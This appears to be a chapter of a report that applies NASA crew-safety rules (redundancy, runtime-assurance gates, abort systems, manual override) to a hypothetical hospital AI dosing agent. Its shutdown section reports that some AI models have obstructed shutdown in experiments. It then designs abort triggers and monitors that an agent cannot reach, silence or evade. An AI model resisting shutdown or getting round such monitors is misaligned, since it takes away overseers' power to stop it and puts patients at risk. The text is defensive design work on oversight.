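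NASA has begun to apply similar thinking to AI. *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, calls for approval records covering every use of AI in flight software, on the grounds that AI decisions must be bounded, transparent and verified before a mission relies on them.

### Similar and dissimilar backups

Similar redundancy means having a second copy of the same thing. It protects against random failures, because both copies are unlikely to fail at the same time, but it may not protect against a design flaw, because the copy has the same flaw and meets the same conditions. Dissimilar redundancy means having a backup that works differently.

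The space shuttle had four computers running the same flight software, so it could lose one and carry on. Engineers worried that a single software error could stop all four, so they added a fifth computer, with separately written software for ascent and reentry, that the crew could switch to.

Russia's Soyuz capsule normally steers during reentry, but if it loses its main attitude control, it can fall along a steeper ballistic path. The crew of the space station's sixth expedition came home this way after a system failed, and landed short of the planned site. Recovery teams did not have an accurate location, so the crew waited in what NASA calls a survival situation. The backup had worked, but nobody had prepared properly for its consequences. Engineers later added a location system.

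A dissimilar backup can still share a weak point with the main system. NASA gives the example of different systems that all draw power through one conduit, so that cutting the conduit disables them all. A single cause that disables several safeguards is called a common-cause failure, and it has a large effect on reliability calculations.

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001). Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If *p* is the failure rate of one channel, the chance that both fail is about

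*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 uses |
| 1 percent | Once in about 91,000 |
| 10 percent | Once in about 10,000 |
| 50 percent | Once in about 2,000 |
| All | Once in 1,000 |

With a tenth of failures shared, the pair is 100 times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Cutting the shared fraction from 10 percent to 1 percent would help about as much as making both channels ten times as reliable.

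### Programs written separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams each write a version of the same program, then taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

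Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs, and Knight and Leveson compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program. Twenty-three programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed.

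But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not quite true at limited numerical precision.

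Knight and Leveson showed that nobody could calculate the method's reliability by multiplying together the failure rates of the separate versions, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. The programs in their experiment were short and written by students, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the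 specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. But the worst groups of three failed 419 times, because the wrong answer wins the vote when most of a group's programs make the same mistake.

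### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A hospital could have a second AI model check the dosing agent's orders. If the checker is a copy of the same model, this is similar redundancy, which may add little protection. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. If two copies that each failed once in 1,000 uses overlapped to that degree, they would fail together about once in 1,060 uses. The main test used one fairly small model, and some of the overlap may come from errors passing from the first agent to the second, so the exact figure will not hold everywhere.

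Switching to a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but switching to a different vendor as well made no further measurable difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, also found that the vendor had only a small effect. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

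The same pattern appears in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among several versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. A hospital might therefore get a more independent check from a less accurate model, but it would also get more false alarms.

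Even when the failures of any two models are only weakly correlated, a larger group can fail together more often than the pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All the models failed together on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that the correlations between pairs predicted. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure by every model. Chen's mathematical point does not depend on that count. How often each pair of models fails together does not determine how often all of them do.

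For three judges that vote, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives an approximate correction. If each judge is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the majority is wrong with probability

*P* + *r*(*p* − *P*), where *P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.42 between their errors raises that to about 5.8 percent, which removes more than a third of the benefit of voting. Voting can also do harm if it includes weak models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent.

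Comparing two answers and stopping when they differ is safer than voting. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results disagreed. A dosing system could similarly run two models and call a pharmacist if their answers differed. This would catch every case in which only one model was wrong, but if the models behaved like those Kim and colleagues tested, it would miss about 60 percent of the cases in which both were wrong.

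The checker should also choose its dose before it sees the agent's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which a model gave diagnoses either before or after a clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, and 3 percent of the time when it answered first. A checker that starts from the agent's answer is therefore less independent of the agent, even if it uses a different model.

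None of these studies measured drug doses, so the hospital would have to run both models on its own cases and count how often they fail together. To rule out a joint failure rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 independent cases without a joint failure. A second model is a useful extra check but a poor candidate for the safeguard that failure tolerance requires.

### Runtime assurance

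A better candidate is a safeguard that contains no AI model. In runtime assurance, a simple component that engineers can verify limits what a complex one may do while it runs. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a safe controller that performs less well, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to restrict the complex controller's authority so that nobody has to verify the controller. Runtime assurance is one way to satisfy NASA's software clause.

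In the hospital, the dosing agent would be the high-performance controller. The safe controller could be a fixed dosing table like those nurses already use, which would take over until staff arrived. The monitor would be a small program, here called the gate, that every order has to pass through. The agent would have no other connection to the pumps, and its instructions to nurses would go through the gate too.

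The gate's designers would first have to state which failures it must handle. NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) calls this statement the failure hypothesis. It divides all possible failures into those a design tolerates and those it does not, and sorts them by whether data is missing, wrong or badly timed, and by whether every observer sees the same error. Applied to the dosing agent, those categories give a list like this:

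| Failure | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing output | The agent stops sending insulin orders | Switches to the dosing table after a set time and calls a nurse |
| Wrong output | The agent orders ten times the intended dose of morphine | Blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, or any increase above a set percentage |
| Output without its preconditions | The agent raises insulin without a recent blood sugar result | Refuses the order |
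| Output in the wrong order | An old order to raise heparin arrives after a newer order to pause it | Rejects any order older than the last one it accepted |
| Different observers see different things | The nurse's screen shows 2 units an hour while the pump delivers 20 | Reads the rate back from the pump and raises an alarm if it differs |

The maximum has to apply to the daily total as well as to each order, or the agent could exceed it through a series of small orders. Heparin also needs a minimum.

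The gate is useful only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the agent. In the accident sequence that begins with a wrongly recorded weight, the separate limit failed to block one dangerous dose in ten. If the gate calculated its limit from that weight, it might fail almost every time. That sequence alone would then kill or disable ten patients a year instead of one, twice the total the safety threshold allows. The gate should therefore take the weight from another source, such as a scale built into the bed, and apply a fixed maximum that does not depend on weight. The agent must not be able to edit any record the gate relies on.

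The gate could also fail. A pump should accept an increase only if the gate has approved it, and should have its own maximum rate in case the gate approves one that is far too high. Two people should separately set the limits in the gate and the pump, because one pharmacist could enter the same wrong limit in both, causing another common-cause failure.

The main drawback of this approach is that a simple monitor makes crude decisions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. If the gate wrongly blocked 1 percent of the agent's two million decisions a year, staff would have to handle about 55 false alarms a day. Looser limits would reduce the alarms but let more harmful doses through.

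Bansal and colleagues propose letting the monitor use the output of AI components, which designers of such systems usually forbid, and derive conditions under which this remains safe. A hospital could apply a simple version of this by letting a second model tighten but never loosen the gate's limits for a particular patient. Engineers could still guarantee the fixed maximum without trusting either model. The second model could cause unnecessary blocks, so the dosing table would have to be safe to fall back on at any time.

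Even a gate that works perfectly cannot catch every harmful order. An insulin rate that one patient needs could kill another, and fixed limits have to be wide enough for both. The hospital would still need the trials and case reviews to find out how often the agent chooses a dose that is within the limits but wrong for the patient.

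## Abort capability and how it is demonstrated

Backups and fixed limits stop many failures before they reach people, but some will get through, so NASA also requires a way to end a mission early and bring the crew home alive. Hospitals would need something similar for an AI dosing agent, and switching it off would not be enough.

### Abort, escape, safe haven and rescue

NASA distinguishes four ways of surviving an emergency:

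- An abort is a forced early return to Earth in the same craft the crew would normally have landed in.
- An escape takes the crew out of that craft because conditions in it are deteriorating fast. An ejection seat is an example.
- A safe haven keeps people alive where they are until help comes, the danger passes or they can make a repair.
- A rescue means that someone else finds the crew, reaches them and takes them to safety.

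Engineers usually call a motor that pulls a capsule off a failing rocket a launch escape system, but by these definitions it performs an abort. An abort relies partly on parachutes and other equipment that every mission uses, so ordinary flights provide some evidence that it will work. Escape equipment, by contrast, may never operate until someone's life depends on it.

### What NASA requires during launch

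A crewed launch system must be able to abort at any time from the launch pad until the spacecraft reaches orbit. It has to cover two failures in particular, which are a complete loss of thrust and a loss of control over the rocket's direction. NASA also has rules for how an abort starts:

- The spacecraft must monitor the rocket and abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because there may be no time for a person to react.
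- The crew must be able to start an abort, and so must ground control. Both will probably have more data than the automatic system.
- Some rockets carry a system that lets safety officers destroy them to protect the public. The destruct command must automatically start an abort, and the destruction must wait until the capsule has had time to get clear.

These rules also affect the path the rocket takes. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle program manager, explains why in a series of blog posts. *Black Zones* (Hale, 2008) defines a "black zone" as a part of the ascent where an engine shutdown would doom the crew even if nothing exploded, because the capsule would fall back so steeply that heat or deceleration would destroy it. Rockets that launch satellites climb steeply because this saves energy. A flatter path can remove most of the black zones, but it reduces how much the rocket can carry on every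 flight, even though an abort may never happen.

NASA acknowledges that monitoring cannot detect every catastrophic failure in advance and that no design can guarantee the crew will survive, so it requires only that the abort system give them the best possible chance.

### Four flight tests

NASA and its contractors have tested abort systems on three current capsules. The table lists the main flight tests since 2015.

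| Test | Conditions | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew Dragon, May 6, 2015 | Launch from a platform on the ground | Rose more than 3,500 feet and splashed down under three parachutes | A moving rocket |
| Orion, July 2, 2019 | About six miles up, just above the speed of sound | Pulled clear of the booster as predicted | Parachutes |
| Starliner, November 4, 2019 | Launch from a stand on the ground | Landed safely on two of its three main parachutes | A moving rocket |
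| Crew Dragon, January 19, 2020 | 85 seconds after launch, at about 1,200 mph | Pulled clear and splashed down safely | The normal trigger setting |

The last test was the most realistic. The capsule's thrusters fired for several seconds and subjected it to a peak of 3.3 g, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX releases preliminary results from Crew Dragon abort test* (2020). The rocket broke up as expected, and the capsule was about 1.5 kilometers away when the rocket's signal stopped. But SpaceX had given the acceleration trigger a special setting to start the abort, so the test showed that the capsule could get away, but not that its normal settings would recognize a real failure in time. The test also did not check Elon Musk's claim that the capsule should, "in principle", survive a rocket explosion before the escape.

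Boeing chose not to do an in-flight test. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing tests crew capsule escape system* (2019) reports that NASA had let both companies choose whether to do one, and that it accepted Boeing's plan to extrapolate from the pad test. Jon Cowart, the NASA manager who defended this plan, had said after SpaceX's pad test that computational methods "still can't beat a flight test" (NASA, 2015). The two statements are compatible if the pad test provides enough data to check the model. But a pad test does not expose the capsule to the airflow it would meet at 1,200 mph, so Boeing had to rely on its model much more than SpaceX did.

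Boeing's pad test also showed why real hardware is worth testing. One parachute did not open because a pin was not through its loop, and a protective sheath hid the mistake before launch, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing Traces Parachute Anomaly to Misplaced Pin, Releases Test Video* (2019). Engineers modeling the abort on a computer would normally assume that the parachutes were connected correctly.

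Orion's test took a middle course. Engineers chose a single point in the ascent that would severely stress the abort system, and used about 900 sensors to compare the flight with their predictions. Sloss (2019) reports in *NASA conducting data deep dive following July's Orion ascent abort test* that the critical measurements were all within or below the predicted range. This test and a pad test in 2010 were the only flight evidence for the system, and NASA relied on models for the rest of the ascent. Two successes in two tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 78 percent, so the tests are valuable mainly as checks on the models.

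An abort system can also create a new danger. In 2019, an explosion destroyed a Crew Dragon during an attempted ground firing of its abort thrusters.

### Two real aborts

On September 26, 1983, a fuel valve failed on a Soyuz rocket about 90 seconds before launch, and the leaking fuel caught fire. The flames burned through the wiring that should have triggered the abort. The two cosmonauts, Vladimir Titov and Gennadi Strekalov, had no controls to trigger it themselves.

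The only remaining option was a radio command. *'We Were Swearing!' Thirty Years Since Russia's Brush With Disaster* (Evans, 2013) describes how two controllers, in separate rooms more than 20 miles from the pad, each had to receive a code word and then press a button within five seconds of each other. This took about ten seconds. The escape motor then pulled the capsule away at 14 to 17 g. The rocket exploded or collapsed two to six seconds later, depending on the account, and both crew members survived.

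The designers had required two controllers to reduce the risk of an accidental abort, according to Drew Ex Machina (2019). That precaution used up most of the time available in a real emergency. The wiring was also vulnerable, and the fire that made the abort necessary disabled the main trigger for it.

The second abort happened in flight on October 11, 2018. *Russians ID Cause of Soyuz Launch Abort, Release Dramatic Rocket Video* (Lewin, 2018) reports that a sensor deformed during assembly caused one of the rocket's four boosters to separate badly and strike the central stage. Inspection had not caught the defect. The rocket lost attitude control, but the abort system separated the capsule, which landed safely with Nick Hague and Alexey Ovchinin aboard.

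### What the shuttle could not survive

The space shuttle could survive the loss of any one of its three main engines by returning to Florida, landing across the Atlantic or continuing to orbit, depending on when the engine failed. If two or three engines failed in the first five or six minutes, it would probably have had to come down in the sea, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no evidence that a crew would survive the impact.

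The shuttle could not detect that a solid rocket booster was about to fail, and the crew could not escape a failing one. The normal separation sequence took 18 seconds. A faster one took about three, but analysis showed that if the crew used it while the boosters were firing, the shuttle would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently.

The space shuttle's solid boosters burned until their fuel was gone, so engineers considered ways to cut their thrust in an emergency. But the sudden loss of thrust could have broken the shuttle apart. Early reviews estimated that strengthening the shuttle to withstand this would add 19,600 pounds. NASA dropped the idea in 1973 and relied instead on building boosters that would not fail. Ejection seats flew on the first four missions, but they could not be provided for a larger crew and would have been little use during launch.

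The commission thought it highly unlikely that any system it considered would have saved Challenger's crew, because the failure was fast and came without warning. This is a reason to prevent such failures, but not to leave out protection against slower ones. NASA later gave crews a way to bail out by parachute, though only from a controlled glide at 30,000 feet or below.

### No rescue from the Moon

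Beyond Earth orbit, the main problem is the time needed to get home. Artemis II, launched on April 1, 2026, took its four astronauts so far from Earth that returning would take days. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) reports that the planned path around the Moon would bring the capsule back to Earth even if something went wrong, and that the crew's suits could keep them alive for up to six days. The path is unusually robust protection because it works even if the crew cannot fire the main engine again.

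Astronauts on the Moon's surface cannot leave without a working engine. Daleo reports in *Watchdog* that NASA has ruled out developing a rescue capability for the early crewed missions. Gizmodo quotes the Inspector General as saying that if the lander is disabled on the surface, "the crew will be lost". NASA's 2023 standard calls for abort capability during the descent to the Moon, with a goal of complete coverage, but its entry for the ascent is left blank for future work. The landers come under the parallel rules for deep-space systems.

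NASA has a practical reason for this decision, because a rescue would need a second lander ready before the emergency, and NASA is still struggling to get its first. But the decision makes a safe haven much less useful, since a crew who cannot expect rescue can only wait for the danger to pass or attempt a repair. According to ArcaMax, the Inspector General also criticized NASA's survival analyses for not considering how the crew would survive after the immediate threat is over.

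### Four requirements for an AI system

For an AI system, an abort means stopping its task and bringing the people affected to a safe state, a condition in which they remain safe after the system has stopped or someone has taken over. NASA's rules suggest four separate requirements:

1. Detect the failure.
2. Stop the harmful action.
3. Bring the people affected to a safe state.
4. Do all of this before the failure causes serious harm.

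The last requirement can be written as

*t*(detect) + *t*(stop) + *t*(safe state) < *t*(harm),

with every time measured from the failure, not from the alarm.

An off switch meets only the second requirement. Suppose the dosing agent sets an insulin pump to ten times the right rate, and the patient's blood sugar becomes dangerously low after 30 minutes. If nobody measures the patient's blood sugar for an hour, even a switch that works instantly is too late. If a nurse notices after 20 minutes and presses the switch, the pump stops, but the insulin already in the patient's body keeps acting, so the patient also needs glucose, which the switch cannot provide.

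The EU AI Act comes closer to an abort requirement. People must be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but the Act sets no time limit and doesn't define the safe state for each use.

### When stopping is dangerous

The safe state for an automated vehicle is called a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Cutting the power at 60 mph would leave nobody in control. The safest place to stop depends on the road. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before.

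A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how stopping can create a hazard. It knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked intersections. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that the replies were delayed. The company then suspended the service and told cars to pull over and park, partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for a single car, but it added to congestion during an emergency when many cars did it together.

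Moving to a better stopping place can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An inquiry commissioned by Cruise found that the car had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. Its rule for reaching a safe state was reasonable, but it had misjudged the situation, so it had already failed the first requirement when it attempted the third.

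Some infusions must not stop. A patient with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, and insulin given into a vein acts only briefly, so an interruption can cause a life-threatening buildup of acids within hours. The dosing agent therefore needs a different safe state for each drug, and sometimes for each failure. The entries below are illustrative, and clinicians would have to correct them.

| Drug | Why stopping the pump is not enough | Possible safe state |
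|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Too much keeps acting after the pump stops; too little is dangerous within hours | If blood sugar is low, stop and give glucose. If data is missing, use the fixed dosing table and measure blood sugar. |
| Heparin | Its effect fades over hours, and clots may then form | If the patient is bleeding, stop and call a physician. Otherwise continue at the last checked rate until a nurse arrives. |
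| Morphine | Breathing can worsen after the last dose | Pause, monitor breathing and have naloxone ready. |
| Gentamicin | Nobody can quickly take back a dose already given | Hold the next dose until a pharmacist has checked the level in the blood. |

Giving gentamicin is the clearest case of an irreversible action, because an abort can prevent the next dose but cannot undo the last one. The shuttle's boosters presented the same problem, since nobody could shut them down after ignition. Actions like these have to be checked before they are taken. A short delay rarely matters for gentamicin, so the hospital could hold each order for ten minutes while separate software checks it.

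A rocket can avoid black zones by flying a less efficient path that keeps an abort possible. Similarly, the agent could change doses in smaller steps than it calculates to be ideal. Patients would reach the right dose a little later, but staff would have more time to correct a mistake. The hospital would have to limit these smaller steps where a slow start is dangerous, for example in a patient with a large clot.

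NASA's rule about destroying a rocket also has a direct equivalent for shutting down the agent's server. If the hospital's IT staff need to do this because of a cyberattack, the shutdown command should first put every patient in a safe state. The server should stop only when that is done or a fixed delay has expired.

### Could an agent prevent its own shutdown?

In experiments, some advanced AI models have obstructed attempts to shut them down, but nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use would do so. A hospital can design its abort system without knowing this, because the trigger must not depend on the agent, whether the agent is frozen, mistaken or working against the people who want to stop it.

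A written instruction may not stop the dosing agent, which could miss it among other messages or finish its current task first. The abort trigger should instead close the gate that checks the agent's orders, so that later orders have no effect. As in a spacecraft, there should be three ways to trigger an abort: automatically, by a nurse at the bedside, and by a pharmacist elsewhere in the hospital. The agent should not be able to access any of these triggers, reopen the gate, or silence an alarm.

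Detection also has to be independent of the agent. The certificate allows the agent to order blood tests. If nothing else ordered them, the agent could keep the gate from detecting an insulin overdose by not ordering a blood sugar test. A monitor that relies only on measurements the agent chooses has much the same flaw as the Soyuz wiring, which failed because it ran through the fire. The gate should therefore order a minimum number of tests on its own schedule.

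This design works for the dosing agent because all its orders pass through one gate. An agent that could run programs on other computers might leave some of those programs running after its connection closed. Its operators would also have to cancel its passwords and access rights, which would require a complete list of both.

### An abort test for the dosing agent

The hospital should test the abort before the agent treats its first patient. The test would use the certified configuration, with pumps that empty into bags and a computer that simulates the patients. Testers would introduce faults and measure the time from each fault to the response. The limits below are examples for clinicians to revise.

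| Injected fault | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| The agent freezes while changing an insulin rate | The dosing table takes over within 2 minutes, and a nurse arrives within 7 |
| The agent keeps sending orders after a stop command | No further order reaches a pump or a nurse |
| Blood sugar falls quickly while the agent sees an old, normal result | The gate stops insulin and raises an alarm within 5 minutes, and a nurse gives glucose within 10 |
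| A heparin pump loses its connection to the gate | The pump raises an alarm within 1 minute, and a nurse takes over within 6 |
| Laboratory results stop arriving on every ward | Every patient is in the automatic safe state within 2 minutes, and nurses have checked all of them within 30 |
| Someone shuts down the agent's server | Every patient is in the automatic safe state before the server stops |

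The fifth fault is the hospital equivalent of the San Francisco power cut. Ward staff who can easily handle one abort may not be able to handle 20 at once, so testers have to run this case on all the wards together.

The automatic part of each response is easy to repeat. Testers should run each fault 300 times, with different patients, doses and timings. If no run fails, that rules out a failure rate above about 1 percent for the conditions tested. Six faults would need 1,800 runs, which would take 15 hours at ten minutes per run with 20 pumps running at once.

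Drills with nurses take staff away from patients, so 60 may be a realistic number. Sixty drills without a late response would rule out a late-response rate above about 5 percent. The drills should be unannounced and include nights, weekends and changes of shift. Ordinary ward staff should set up the pumps, because Boeing's missing pin was the kind of mistake that specialists preparing a demonstration might not make on a normal day.

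The system passes only if every run reaches the safe state in time. After a failure, the developer has to find and correct the cause, and the count for that fault restarts at zero. Otherwise the developer could repeat the test until it produced a good result. Testers also have to use the normal alarm settings. A special setting, like the one in SpaceX's in-flight test, would show that the abort works but not that the alarms would trigger it at their normal settings.

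The hospital should repeat all the automatic runs after any change to the agent, gate, pumps or data connections. It should repeat the drills every six months and whenever a ward changes its staffing. A new version of the model should not change the results for the second fault, because the gate is supposed to block orders from any version. If it does, the abort depends on the agent in some way the designers missed.

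### False aborts

The main objection to sensitive triggers is that unnecessary aborts also cause harm. In 1985, faulty temperature sensors led the shuttle's computer to shut down a working main engine. The flight was far enough along to continue to orbit, and NASA then spent a lot of time developing more reliable sensors, according to Hale. The Challenger commission also warned that any system for cutting the boosters' thrust must never do so without a command.

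A simple calculation shows when an uncertain alarm justifies an abort. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *d* the chance of serious harm if the system carries on through a real failure, and *a* the chance of serious harm from the abort itself. Aborting is safer if

*p* × *d* > *a*.

If an unhandled rocket failure always kills the crew and an abort kills them 10 percent of the time, the crew should abort whenever the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being real. For the dosing agent, suppose that ignoring a real overdose causes lasting harm 1 time in 20, while an abort does so 1 time in 2,000, for example through a mistake during the handover to staff. An abort is then worthwhile even if 98 of 100 alarms are false.

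That calculation treats each alarm separately, but if almost every alarm is false, nurses will begin to respond more slowly, and a real overdose will become more dangerous. One unnecessary abort in every 100 stays would also add up to 1,000 a year, which would harm about one patient every two years. One in every ten stays would harm five patients a year, as many as the agent's whole safety threshold allows. The hospital should therefore count harm from aborts against that threshold, and use drills and case reviews to replace the assumed figures with measured ones.

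Milder responses can reduce the harm from false alarms. The gate could block one suspicious order without switching the patient back to the dosing table, just as the shuttle could keep flying after losing one engine. It would start a full abort only after repeated blocked orders, missing data or a dangerous measurement.

To prevent false aborts, the Soviet designers required two people to agree before an abort, which nearly killed two cosmonauts. In a hospital, any nurse or pharmacist should be able to stop the AI agent alone, but two people should have to agree before it starts again.

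## Human control and override

If the dosing agent sets one dose wrongly, a nurse should be able to correct that dose and leave the rest of the agent's work alone, because stopping the agent is not always the best response to a mistake. NASA likewise requires that the crew be able not only to abort but also to see what the spacecraft is doing, overrule its software and fly it themselves.

### What the crew must be able to do

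NASA requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control a system wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. The crew does not need a separate switch for every part. For example, a throttle that moves the valves feeding an engine together is enough, because nobody could work them individually. People on the ground need similar controls for times when the crew is unavailable.

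The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. They must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and its attitude, the direction it points. At minimum, this means being able to bypass the automated guidance and command any path the vehicle can fly. The most robust way to provide this control is a separate system that bypasses the failed one. Boeing's Starliner has something close to this, a backup mode that links the hand controllers directly to the thrusters, as astronaut Butch Wilmore told Barber (2025).

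Choosing among options that a spacecraft's guidance system offers does not count as manual control. If a lander's computer has misjudged its height, that error affects every landing site it offers, and the crew cannot avoid it by choosing a different one. A nurse would have the same problem if an AI dosing agent offered three insulin rates, all calculated from the same wrong patient weight.

NASA exempts roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb from Earth from its manual control requirement. In thick air, a small deviation can overheat the rocket or break it apart, and usually only the guidance system can work out the safe path. A pilot would add nothing by copying the computer's instructions by hand. The same reasoning applies to a nurse who retypes an AI agent's dose into a pump. Her involvement makes the patient safer only if she has information the agent lacks or can check the dose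 another way.

NASA sets a simpler minimum for an uncrewed craft approaching a crewed one in orbit. The crew must be able to command it to hold, continue or break off its approach. This is a good model for AI systems used at the bedside, where a nurse needs a few commands that always work more than access to every setting.

### Controls that people can use

In June 1997, a cosmonaut on the Mir space station steered a cargo ship by remote control, using a television picture and no reliable measure of its distance. He had full manual control but could not judge how fast the ship was approaching, and it hit the station and punctured a module. NASA therefore requires displays, windows or instruments good enough to fly the spacecraft with, and tests them in a cockpit.

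It also requires pilots to rate the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper set out in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969). The pilot flies a specific task, such as holding a position within set limits, and then answers up to three questions. Is the vehicle controllable? Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? Is it satisfactory without improvement? The answers narrow the scale to a group of ratings, and the pilot picks one based on how much extra effort it took to compensate for the vehicle's faults.

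| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory, with little or no extra effort |
| 4–6 | Adequate, but with faults that warrant improvement |
| 7–9 | Controllable, but not adequate at a tolerable workload |
| 10 | The pilot will lose control during part of the task |

A spacecraft with no failures must score 3 or better. NASA may accept 4 to 6 if the task is inherently difficult or a failure has degraded the controls.

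For controls other than piloting, NASA notes that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, while a slow one can lead people to repeat a command. A nurse who pressed "raise by one unit" twice because the screen lagged would double the intended increase.

The scale is missing something important as a model for supervising AI. It does not measure whether someone watching a machine would realize that they needed to take over, because a test pilot already knows that it is time to fly.

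### Crew Dragon's waiver and the Starship dispute

NASA gave SpaceX a waiver from the manual-control requirement for Crew Dragon. The crew still has manual controls, which astronauts tested in flight on the first crewed mission in 2020. According to Tribou, in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*, Dragon had made all its dockings automatically as of March 2026.

In its March 2026 report, NASA's Inspector General noted that SpaceX had years of experience with cargo Dragons before it carried people. Those capsules had reached the International Space Station 20 times. That record is useful evidence, but on its own it rules out only failure rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. It also comes from capsules that the station's robotic arm caught, whereas Crew Dragon docks itself.

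Starship's lunar lander will have much less of a record before it carries a crew. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* confirms that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the lander's design lets the crew override the automation during descent. The Inspector General wrote that NASA's own tracking of this risk showed a "worsening trend", according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. The critical design review had slipped to August 2026, according to New Space Economy. If the two sides did not settle the matter before that review, automation could become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make late and expensive changes. The Inspector General thought this made a request for another waiver more likely. Blue Origin had not yet made key decisions about manual control of its own lander.

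The Inspector General recommended that NASA study the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed. One lesson should be that the waiver was based on a flight record, which Starship cannot build from a single uncrewed landing. Although a tight schedule is a reason to want a waiver, it doesn't show that the automation works.

### Wilmore's approach to the station

Starliner's first crewed flight, in June 2024, is the best recent test of manual control. According to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), the commander, Butch Wilmore, steered the capsule so precisely on launch day that he considered giving it the top rating of 1, which he had never given in years of flight testing. The next day, thrusters began to fail as the capsule neared the station. Berger reports in *Starliner’s flight to the space station was far wilder* that Wilmore took manual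 control about 260 meters away. Wilmore told him that the handling was now "sluggish", and after a fourth thruster failed, Wilmore could no longer move the capsule forward.

Mission Control wanted to restart the thrusters, so Wilmore had to take his hands off the controls while the capsule drifted. Two thrusters came back, another failed, and a second attempt recovered all but one. Wilmore then had to decide whether to return to automatic flight. He hesitated because he feared he might not regain manual control, but he switched back, and the capsule docked itself.

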